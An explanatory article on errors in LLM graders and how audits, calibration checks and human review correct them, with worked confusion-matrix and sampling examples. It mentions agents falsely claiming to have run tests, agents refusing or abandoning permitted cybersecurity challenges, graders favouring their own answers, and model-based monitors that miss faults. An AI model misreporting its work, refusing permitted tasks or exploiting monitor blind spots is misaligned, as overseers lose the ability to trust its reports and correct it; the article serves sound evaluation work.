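# Correcting wrong and overconfident labels from LLM graders through second review and human feedback

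## What an LLM grader is and how its labels go wrong

A large language model (LLM) grader is a language model with written instructions that assigns a label or a score to a piece of text. The text is usually another model's output, such as an exam answer, a summary, or the full record of an AI agent's work on a task. Researchers also call it an "LLM judge" or an "autograder". They use graders because having people read the text is slow and expensive. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives about 200 person-hours as the time needed to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs.

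The method is commonly called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name that comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-4 compare chatbot answers and found that it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that the position and length of an answer biased LLM graders. They suspected that some graders favoured their own answers too, but didn't have enough data to confirm it.

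### The parts of a grader and the uses of its labels

A grader has four parts: the item it reads, the rubric (the written criteria for when each label applies), the underlying model, and the output format. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, illustrates these parts with a refusal detector. Agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and some transcripts showed them refusing to continue. A keyword search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals worded differently, so the team built a grader.

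The grader read the whole transcript, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Its rubric had four categories: earnest attempt, partial refusal, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal with no attempt. It returned a structured record with a label, an explanation and references to the relevant messages. In early runs the model sometimes carried on with the agent's task instead of grading the transcript, so the team reworded the prompt. They later noticed that some agents gave up and called the challenge unsolvable, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. Changing a definition in the rubric can therefore change the correct label for a transcript, even if the transcript and the model stay the same.

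Any part of a grader can introduce errors. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) sensibly counts each pairing of a model with a prompt as a separate grader. Dubois and colleagues likewise advise retesting the whole setup after a change of model. The output format matters too. In the student-program study, 9.7% of the graders' outputs had no usable label because fields were missing or did not match.

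A verdict is the label a grader gives to one item, along with the grader's reason if there is one. The label may be a yes or no, a category, a count, a point on a scale, or a preference between two items. Verdicts have three main uses.

Evaluators average an LLM grader's verdicts over many items to get a benchmark score, which they use to say how good a system is. Graders are also used to search transcripts for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used its open-source testing tool Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates scenarios for the model under test, and a judge model scores the resulting transcripts. Human reviewers then read the transcripts that the judge scored as most concerning. At OpenAI, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, ran graders over real conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, to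 find misbehaviour that nobody had listed beforehand. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's current system for monitoring its own agents, which includes a model-based reviewer and people who respond to what the system finds.

The remaining use of graders is in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI lists grading during reinforcement learning among the areas where it made alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra. A grader that consistently rewards the wrong thing can shape the trained model's behaviour.

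### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To test a grader, an evaluator compares its verdicts with reference labels, which the evaluator treats as correct for the test and which usually come from people. For a yes-or-no question, the results fit in a four-cell table called a confusion matrix. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent transcripts, and in 100 of them the agent claims to have run tests that it never ran. The grader flags a transcript when it judges that this fault is present. It flags 90% of the transcripts that contain the fault and passes 95% of those that do not.

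| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fault absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the grader labels correctly, here 90 of 100. Specificity is the same share for truly negative items, here 9,405 of 9,900. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90 of 585, or about 15%. Someone who opens a flagged transcript will find nothing wrong in more than five cases out of six, although both error rates look respectable. The reason is that 5% of a very large clean pile outnumbers 90% of a small faulty one. If π is the share of items that contain the fault, then

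precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)].

Precision therefore depends on the material as well as on the grader. On 10,000 transcripts of which half contain the fault, the same grader makes 4,500 right flags and 250 wrong ones, a precision of about 95%. Test sets often contain a higher share of faults than ordinary traffic. Sheahan deliberately raised the share of problem behaviour in the set used to test OpenAI's graders. This is a reasonable way to get enough positive cases, but a precision figure from such a set will overstate the grader's precision in production. If one transcript in a hundred contains the fault and sensitivity is still 90%, specificity must reach about 99.1% for half the flags to be right.

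Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reveal this problem. The grader in the table is about 95% accurate, but a grader that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate while missing every case it should flag.

Sensitivity and specificity also swap when the evaluator changes which label counts as positive. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as graders of programming feedback and treated "valid" as the positive label. Most of the models recognised over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. With "invalid" as the positive label, those same graders have a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a grader with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 91% accurate while missing three quarters of the invalid feedback.

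Some graders attach a confidence to each verdict. A grader is well calibrated if that confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are right. For example, if a well-calibrated grader reports 90% confidence on 200 verdicts, about 180 of them are right. For severity scores, Apollo Research (2026) distinguishes between relative and absolute calibration. Finding the 50 worst transcripts requires only relative calibration, meaning that the scores rank the transcripts correctly, while sending every transcript that scores above 8 to review requires absolute calibration, meaning that the scores themselves are right.

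### Four kinds of error and their remedies

A grader may read the same customer-service chat five times and label it "polite" three times and "rude" twice, because language models generate text by random sampling. Taking the majority label over repeated readings reduces this random error, provided the grader is right more often than wrong on the item.

Variation between runs may be a small part of the problem, because a grader can give nearly identical labels every time and still be wrong. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 models five times on the same material with each of three prompts, with the randomness setting at zero, and agreement between runs was always above 95%. They did not measure correctness. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both. Two small models scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100, and all three scores were identical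 for 97.3% of answers with one model and 92.3% with the other. Yet their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, and their scores were about 23 and 10 points too high. The nine raters agreed closely with each other, so human disagreement does not explain the gap. These were weak graders scoring the work of an even weaker model, and the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger ones.

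A grader is biased when its errors tend to go in one direction. For example, a grader that looks for destructive actions might flag every file deletion, including deletions of temporary files that the agent had created a minute earlier, and flag them all again on a second reading. The graders of programming feedback had the opposite bias and passed too much.

Asking the same grader again does not correct such an error, because every repeat shares it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small model judge a deliberately tricky set of answer pairs several times and took the majority verdict. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5% and a majority of five 48.2%. Across that model's family, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes was between 0.944 and 0.972, where 1 would mean that the repeats always fail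 together.

Grading more items reduces sampling noise but not the grader's systematic distortion, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out. *CyclicJudge* (2026) analyzes the two separately for the same reason. A better model helps somewhat, but does not remove the bias. Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of two answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from their smallest model and 14.7% from a much more accurate one. Correcting a biased grader requires changing the criteria it applies, for example by excluding temporary files in the rubric or raising the threshold for a flag.

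A grader is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. Suppose it marks 100 answers "factually correct", each with 95% confidence, and 70 of them are correct. "Correct" may still be the best single guess for each answer. The harm comes when a team accepts high-confidence verdicts unread and sends only the doubtful ones to people, because nobody then reviews the 30 errors. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found overconfidence in most of the models they tested. The remedy is to compare stated confidence with reference labels and then read "95%" as 70%, which leaves the labels unchanged.

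The last kind is the overly opinionated verdict, a firm label on an item that the rubric or the evidence leaves open. For example, a rubric might tell the grader to flag rude replies, and an assistant has written "As I explained above, the form is on page two." Some careful readers would call that curt and others would call it clear, but the grader labels it "rude". The problem is that the label is too firm, though it is awkward to call this an ordinary error because the item has no correct label.

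*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes rating indeterminacy, in which the same rater may find several labels reasonable because context is missing or the rubric defines a property such as toxicity only loosely. Forcing raters to choose between "yes" and "no" discards that information. Labels split evenly when half the raters firmly think "yes" and half firmly think "no", but they can also split evenly when every rater finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. Guerdan and colleagues proved that the set of answers raters found reasonable can't be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions specify how to label items where several answers are reasonable. They propose either adding a "maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, or letting raters select every label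 that could apply.

In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, several models returned the label "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". An output parser would treat that as a formatting failure, but the label may well have described the item fairly. More votes or a stronger model will not resolve such a case. Someone has to decide what the rubric means, supply the missing context, or leave the label open.

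### The label, the grader and the total

A correction can have three quite different targets, and the most direct is the individual label. Of the 10,000 transcripts, a reviewer reads the 585 that were flagged and removes the 495 wrong flags. The 10 missed cases remain because they are among the 9,415 transcripts that passed, which the reviewer had no reason to open. Correcting individual labels makes sense when somebody will act on each one, for instance by investigating a particular agent run.

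Correcting the grader means changing its rubric, prompt, model or threshold so that later verdicts improve. If a clearer rubric raises specificity from 95% to 99% and leaves sensitivity unchanged, wrong flags on the same material fall from 495 to 99, and precision rises from about 15% to about 48%. Existing labels don't change until someone runs the new grader on them. The old error rates don't apply to the new grader.

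The grader flags 5.85% of the 10,000 transcripts, but only 1% contain the fault. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can correct this total without reading any transcripts. If no transcript contained the fault, the grader would still be expected to flag 5% of them, or 500. Each faulty transcript raises the expected number of flags by 0.85, the difference between a 90% and a 5% chance of a flag. Dividing the 85 flags above 500 by 0.85 gives an estimate of 100 faulty transcripts, but doesn't identify which ones they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a set of items with human labels, which can be used to estimate the error rates, as essential for this kind of correction.

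Comparisons between systems also depend on totals. Suppose a newer agent commits the fault in 50 transcripts out of 10,000 instead of 100. The same grader would flag about 542 of its transcripts, compared with 585 for the older agent, so flags would fall by only 7% even though the real fault rate halved. An evaluator can correct for this if the grader has the same error rates on both agents. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* shows that if the grader's sensitivity or specificity differs between the agents, the comparison has an additional bias that no common rescaling removes, and an evaluator needs human labels from both systems to estimate it.

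Grader errors can distort published figures. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flagging system had the same error rates on both models, and some of its flags were false, the real fall in such behaviour was larger than half. If the system was less likely to flag Astra's style of working, the real fall could have been smaller.

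## Measuring a grader's errors before correcting them

An audit measures a grader's errors by having people label some of the items the grader has labelled. Researchers often skip this step. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers that test how well language models express uncertainty. In 61 of them, an automated judge, most often an LLM, decided which answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 papers checked the judge's decisions against people's.

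Without an audit, a grader that does no better than chance can go unnoticed. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes graders at Meta that had scored business chat agents for over a year before anyone compared the combined result with audited human labels. The comparison used sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags faulty and clean conversations equally often. At detecting conversations where the agent could have helped but did not, the graders scored −0.022, even though tests of the separate components had all looked acceptable.

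### The audit step by step

The audit starts with the rubric, because the grader and the people checking it have to apply the same one. Dubois and colleagues advise putting everything that affects a label into the rubric and keeping the prompt for process, such as the output format. If the prompt adds that refusals in the first message don't count, and the human reviewers never see that line, the audit will count the resulting disagreements as grader errors.

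When a system combines several model decisions into one verdict, the evaluator also has to decide which label to audit. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checked only the final labels of such a system, because most of the individual decisions could be right and the final label still wrong. The Meta result supports that choice.

Next, the evaluator runs the grader and checks how often each label occurs before paying anyone to label. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied whether small models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Their grader could return CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The first run gave 190 CORRECT, 10 RETRACTED and none of the other two, so a model with only 1.5 billion parameters appeared to be 100% accurate on trivia questions. They knew this was impossible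 because they had read transcripts in which the model answered incorrectly. The error came from the code that read the grader's output, which searched for the string CORRECT first and therefore also matched INCORRECT. They fixed it by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they only had to rerun the grader, which took minutes.

Counting unreadable outputs is also useful. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, found no readable score in as many as 21% of one grader's replies. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved the failure rate between 2% and 11%. Repeating a run is another easy check. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), rewording the rubric changed no more labels than rerunning the identical rubric, so the labels did not depend on one phrasing. Such checks find broken code and fragile prompts,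 but finding a stable bias requires human labels.

The evaluator then draws the audit sample. A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it wastes effort when faults are rare. In the earlier example, where the grader flagged 585 of 10,000 agent transcripts, a random sample of 500 would contain about 29 flagged transcripts and 5 faulty ones. Dubois and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the items into groups and draws from each. They group items by the grader's label, by how uncertain the verdict is, and by whether the agent passed or failed its task. They also recommend reviewing items the grader did not flag, since those are the only place to find faults it missed.

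Sampling within each group should be random. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the manual page for the software in the guide, describes a looser method in which the user browses transcripts and picks good examples. The manual presents this as a rough heuristic, and it is a quick way to check whether a prompt change helped. Users can't estimate an error rate from these examples, because people tend to pick clear cases.

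Stratified samples need weights. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 585 flagged transcripts and find the fault in 31, then read 300 of the 9,415 passed ones and find it in none. Without weights, the grader passed 300 of the 469 clean transcripts, a specificity of 64%. That figure is far too low because flagged transcripts are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Each reviewed flag represents 585/200, or about 2.9 transcripts, and each reviewed pass represents 9,415/300, or about 31.4. With these weights, there are about 494 clean flagged transcripts and 9,415 clean passed ones, so specificity is 95%.

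Reviewers should label without seeing the grader's verdict, since seeing it tends to bias their own labels towards it. Dubois and colleagues add that reviewers should not know which result the researcher expects, and that researchers who check their own grader should shuffle the items. One careful person is enough to label an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but labeling harmfulness or tone takes several people.

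Published audits differ in whether reviewers see the grader's label before choosing their own. *Averaging Bias* (2026) hid all model predictions from an annotator who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) checked a random 20% of its graders' results by hand against the recorded verdicts and confirmed 261 of 272 (96%). The random sample is a strength, but reviewers might well have confirmed fewer verdicts if they had labelled the items themselves first.

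### Computing the rates and reading the disagreements

Once the labels are available, the evaluator computes sensitivity, specificity and precision. Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these, for the same reason that accuracy is. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used a panel of LLMs to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. The panel flagged 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flagged pair was faulty, the panel missed more than two thirds of the faulty pairs.

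Many papers report Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for developers, sets a target kappa of at least 0.61, but kappa depends on how common the fault is. The grader in the transcript example agrees with the truth on 94.95% of items, but chance alone would give 93.27%, so its kappa is only 0.25. If half the transcripts contained the fault, the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a kappa of 0.85. Luo and Gao's measure is 0.85 in both cases. A fixed kappa target therefore means little unless the fault is about as common in the audit sample as in the material the grader will label.

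The evaluator then reads the items on which the grader and the people disagree, and notes the direction of the errors. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), three annotators checked GPT-5.6 Sol as a grader of four models' answers. Agreement was between 90% and 93%. The grader's and annotators' rates of fully correct answers differed by only 1.44 percentage points on average, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. The grader's rate was higher for all four models. The gap was largest, at 2.0 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol's own answers. This is weak evidence of favouritism, since a difference this small may be chance.

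Luo and Gao treat each disagreement between the grader and a human label as a possible error in the label, a gap in the guidelines, or an error by the grader, without assuming which it is.

The refusal detector that Dubois and colleagues built shows that this reading can help even when scores are good. One of the researchers labelled the validation set, since refusal is fairly objective. On 400 samples, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.998 for refusal against no refusal. (F1 combines precision P and sensitivity S as 2PS/(P + S).) It chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in connection with these scores, so it is unclear which model produced them. Reading the validation results still led the team to widen the definition of indirect refusal, as described earlier.

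They then compared the revised detector with the same validation set. This was a sensible way to check that the revision broke nothing, but it was not an independent test because the set had already shaped the rubric. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning a grader on items completely separate from those used to measure it. A team with 400 labelled items could use 150 to revise the rubric and leave the other 250 unread until the grader is final.

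### What a sample of a given size can show

Dubois and colleagues found it hard to choose a sample size. They reviewed 25% of their dataset, a figure based on an earlier METR report, and list the question as unresolved. The precision of an estimated error rate depends mostly on the number of items reviewed, so a percentage is a weak guide. Reviewing 25% of 80 transcripts gives a sample of 20, while 25% of 80,000 gives 20,000.

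Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random verdicts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n verdicts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the evaluator can only say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is approximately 3/n.

| Random items reviewed, no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
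|---:|---:|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When the sample does contain errors, the true error rate could be higher or lower than the measured one. *Adapt or Calibrate?* found 96.5% agreement between its grader and a person on 200 items, with a 95% interval from 92.9% to 98.6%, so the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 7.1%, a fivefold range.

A grader with a small error rate on the transcripts it passes can also miss a large share of the faulty ones. In the transcript example, the reviewers read 300 of the 9,415 passed transcripts and found no faults. That result is still consistent with a 1% error rate, which would mean about 94 missed faulty transcripts. The flagged pile holds about 90 faulty transcripts, so the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere from 49% (90 of 184) to 100%. The grader actually missed 10, and a random sample of 300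 would include none of them about 72% of the time. To show that it missed no more than 10, reviewers would have to read over 2,000 passed transcripts and find no faults.

Few evaluators have the resources for that. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader detector and reading what it flags. For example, if the target is cheating through the internet, the broader detector could flag any internet use. This finds missed cases much faster than reading at random, but it doesn't give an upper limit on how many cases both detectors miss.

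The uncertainty in a sensitivity estimate depends mainly on how many truly positive items the sample contains. If a grader catches 18 of 20 faulty items, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* compared its best LLM validator with a panel of three people. The LLM's F1 was 0.077 lower, but with only 19 faulty pairs, the interval on the difference ran from −0.304 to +0.150, so the comparison doesn't establish which was better.

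Splitting a sample into subgroups leaves even fewer items in each. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used 200 human-checked responses to a benchmark of harmful requests, but most of the benchmark's categories had too few responses for a separate error rate. *ProactBench* (2026) had about four items for each combination of model and situation, so it claims only that its grader is good enough for aggregate comparisons. An evaluator who plans to compare two models should therefore set the sample size for each model separately.

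### Measuring overconfidence

If the grader states a confidence, the same human labels show whether that confidence is right. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right. The result is a reliability table. Here is an invented one for 200 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
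|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 15 | 75% | −15 points |
| 70–89% | 60 | 80% | 42 | 70% | +10 points |
| 90–100% | 120 | 96% | 90 | 75% | +21 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number. It averages the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each group by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = (20/200) × 0.15 + (60/200) × 0.10 + (120/200) × 0.21 = 0.171.

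The table is more useful than the number. The top group contains 30 of the 53 errors, so a team that rechecked only verdicts below 90% confidence would miss more than half of them. Accuracy is nearly flat across the groups, so this grader's confidence is almost no help in identifying wrong verdicts. The 15-point gap in the first row may be noise, because with 20 verdicts, a perfectly calibrated group's accuracy would often differ from its confidence by about 11 points.

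ECE depends on how the verdicts are grouped. Putting all 200 in one group gives 0.141, because the underconfident row then cancels part of the overconfidence. ECE can also be zero for a grader whose stated confidence gives no help in finding errors, such as one that states 73.5%, its overall accuracy, for every verdict. For such reasons, Afrin and Shihab treat ECE as a secondary measure and rely more on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

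Tian and colleagues measured overconfidence in 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. Each model picked the better answer. The researchers obtained its confidence in three ways: by asking for a number from 0 to 100, by running the question ten times and taking the share of runs that gave the majority choice, and by reading the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The table gives some of their results, with expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

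| Model | Accuracy when stating confidence | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement over ten runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 |

Estimating a grader's confidence from agreement between runs, rather than asking for it, nearly doubled the calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4 but halved it for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error rose for Claude Sonnet 4 because a model that repeats the same wrong choice ten times gets a confidence of 100%. An evaluator therefore has to test which method works for their grader.

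The results show more clearly that the models are overconfident than by how much. Several models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. If they counted unreadable or inconsistent answers as wrong, that rule accounts for part of the measured overconfidence.

Newer models are still overconfident, though most of the 2026 measurements concern answering questions, not grading. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.108, and the widest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much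 better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, so a team can't just pick the strongest model and trust its confidence.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) measures the error most similar to a grader's overly opinionated verdict. GPT-6 Luna was asked to choose the right legal holding from a list or abstain. When the list contained no right answer, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Making it abstain when its confidence was below 0.90 removed many of the wrong picks, but finding a threshold that works requires labelled data.

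*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares an LLM grader's confidence with how often it agreed with people. The LLM judged which of two stories was more like a reference story and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. At levels 2 and 3, it agreed with people no more often than chance. At level 5, which covered most of the samples, it agreed with them 94.6% to 97.0% of the time when the human annotators were also confident. Those are presumably the easier stories, and an evaluator can't tell in advance where people will be confident, so the figures overstate how reliable a level-5 verdict is on its own.

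Calibration measured on one task may not hold on another. When Afrin and Shihab fitted a correction to graders' confidence on one kind of task and applied it to a different kind, it made the confidence worse in 34% of transfers. When they fitted the same type of correction on 16 labelled items from the new task, this share fell to 12%. Labelling a few items from each new task takes little work, so it is worth doing even though their main graders were small open models.

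*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* proposes using confidence only to divide the outputs into groups, and estimating each group's accuracy from a human-checked sample. In the invented table, the evaluator would ignore the 96% and use the 75%.

### When the reference labels are in doubt

An audit treats human labels as correct, but they are sometimes wrong, and these errors distort the results more when faults are rare. Suppose a perfect grader flags exactly the 100 faulty transcripts among 10,000, and a reviewer also recognises all 100 but wrongly marks 2% of the 9,900 clean ones as faulty. The reference labels then contain 298 faults, of which the grader flagged 100, so its measured sensitivity is 34%. Formulas can adjust totals for human error, but they require an estimate of how often the reviewers are wrong, so it helps to have two people label part of the sample independently.

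Such double labels also show how far people agree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a grader to judge whether models gave in to misleading arguments, and two people labelled 30 of the same items. Kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and grader. The paper attributes the disagreement more to unclear cases, mostly on the border of partial capitulation, than to any systematic failure of the grader. That may be right, but 30 items are too few to establish it, and a biased grader can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other.

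Discussion can settle some of these cases. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), annotators initially disagreed on three items. They resolved two through discussion, in both cases dropping a strict reading that the LLM graders had also used. A majority vote that included the graders would have confirmed the mistake. The annotators never agreed on the third item, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. One exclusion out of about 600 items does no harm, but if a task is vague, dropping every contested item would leave only the easy ones and overstate the grader's accuracy. A report should therefore include the number of excluded items.

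Where people legitimately differ on labels, an evaluator can check whether the grader is at least as good as one more person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a statistical test for this. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM's label fits the remaining people's labels at least as well as the omitted person's label does. For example, if the LLM and the remaining people label a reply "rude" and the omitted person labels it "polite", the LLM's label fits better. The average share of items on which the LLM does at least as well is its "average advantage probability". The test also makes some allowance for the LLM being cheaper than a person.

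Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs with four prompting techniques on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one combination passed. Passing means that the LLM fits in with the group of annotators, but the whole group may be wrong, and an LLM that shares their errors will pass more easily because of it. Rare faults are also hard to test for, because at a rate of 1%, a sample of 100 would contain about one faulty item. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for labels this unbalanced.

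Expert answer keys can be wrong too, and this is more likely to matter as models get better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions from the experts who supplied the problems. It graded the agents by comparing numerical answers, because an LLM grader would have added errors of its own. At first, GPT-6 Astra was marked wrong on several problems it had solved. The researchers went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, and each wrong solution left in the key would have lowered it by two percentage points.

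After the final runs, an automated analysis also found two problems that didn't specify which convention to use. The researchers extended the key to accept the conventions the agents had used. If they had audited an LLM grader against the original key, they would have counted it as wrong for accepting good answers.

The errors in the physics key were found because a strong model's answers differed from it. When the model and the key have the same wrong answer, nobody has a reason to recheck it. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answer is a long number that nobody could guess, but a grader and a reviewer can easily both be wrong about a yes-or-no label. An evaluator who rechecks only the disagreements will miss those cases, so a second reviewer should also check a random sample of the items on which the grader and the first reviewer agreed.

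## Choosing which labels to check again

An audit estimates how many of a grader's verdicts are wrong, but it identifies only the errors in the sample that people read. A team with 10,000 verdicts and time to recheck 500 wants those 500 to contain as many errors as possible. To pick them, the team needs a signal, meaning a number that tends to differ between right and wrong verdicts.

Researchers often measure a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a confidence signal, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure calibration. A grader that states 99% for every right verdict and 98% for every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even if half its verdicts are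 wrong.

### What each signal costs and misses

| Signal | Extra cost | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | Wrong verdicts with a high stated confidence |
| Token probability | None, if the provider reveals it | Wrong labels with a high probability |
| Variation across runs | One full grading per run | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Disagreement between models | One full grading per model | Errors the models share |
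| Closeness to a threshold | None, if the grader gives a score | Scores that are wrong by a wide margin |
| Cost of an error | Someone's time to estimate the costs | Errors on items that seem unimportant |

Any model can be asked to state its confidence, but for older models the answer is nearly useless for finding wrong labels. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) had four open models choose the better of two answers on three datasets with human preferences. The AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 in every case. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo on two similar datasets and found an only slightly better AUROC of about 0.55.

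Newer models can do much better if they reason before giving a probability. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability that an agent had completed its task. On web tasks, the AUROC was 0.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 5. On tool-use dialogues, it was 0.79 and 0.85, respectively. These figures measure how well the probability separates successful runs from failed ones, not right verdicts from wrong ones, so they aren't directly comparable with the older results.

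A token probability is the probability the model assigned to the label it chose. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.80. It doesn't flag errors caused by a consistent bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. To correct for this, they grade each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. If the grader gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%, and the pair goes to the top of the review list. Averaging doubles the number of gradings. It improved the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by 0.01 or less in five of them. Swapping the order would not remove a bias towards long answers, because the longer answer is the same one in both orders.

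Measuring how a grader's labels vary across runs requires grading each item several times, and is often a weak way to find wrong labels. On the web tasks, Gan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.69 from the share of Claude Sonnet 5's votes over ten runs, compared with 0.91 from one stated probability. Varying the prompt between runs can help. Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4-turbo five times, each time with example judgments from a different human annotator, and averaged the probabilities. On one dataset, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 for a plain token probability to 0.72. Examples with random labels gave 0.71, so most of the gain did not come from imitating real annotators.

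Checking a label with a second model costs about as much as running the first model again, but a model with different training is less likely to make the same mistake. Both models will still get the label wrong if, for example, the rubric misleads them in the same way.

When a team uses a cut-off to act on a grader's scores, it is useful to recheck the scores closest to the cut-off. If transcripts that score 8 or more go to an investigator, a small scoring error could change what happens to a transcript that scored 7.9. Checking only scores near the cut-off would miss a transcript that deserved a 9 but got a 2. When the grader chooses between several options, the equivalent signal is the margin between the top two.

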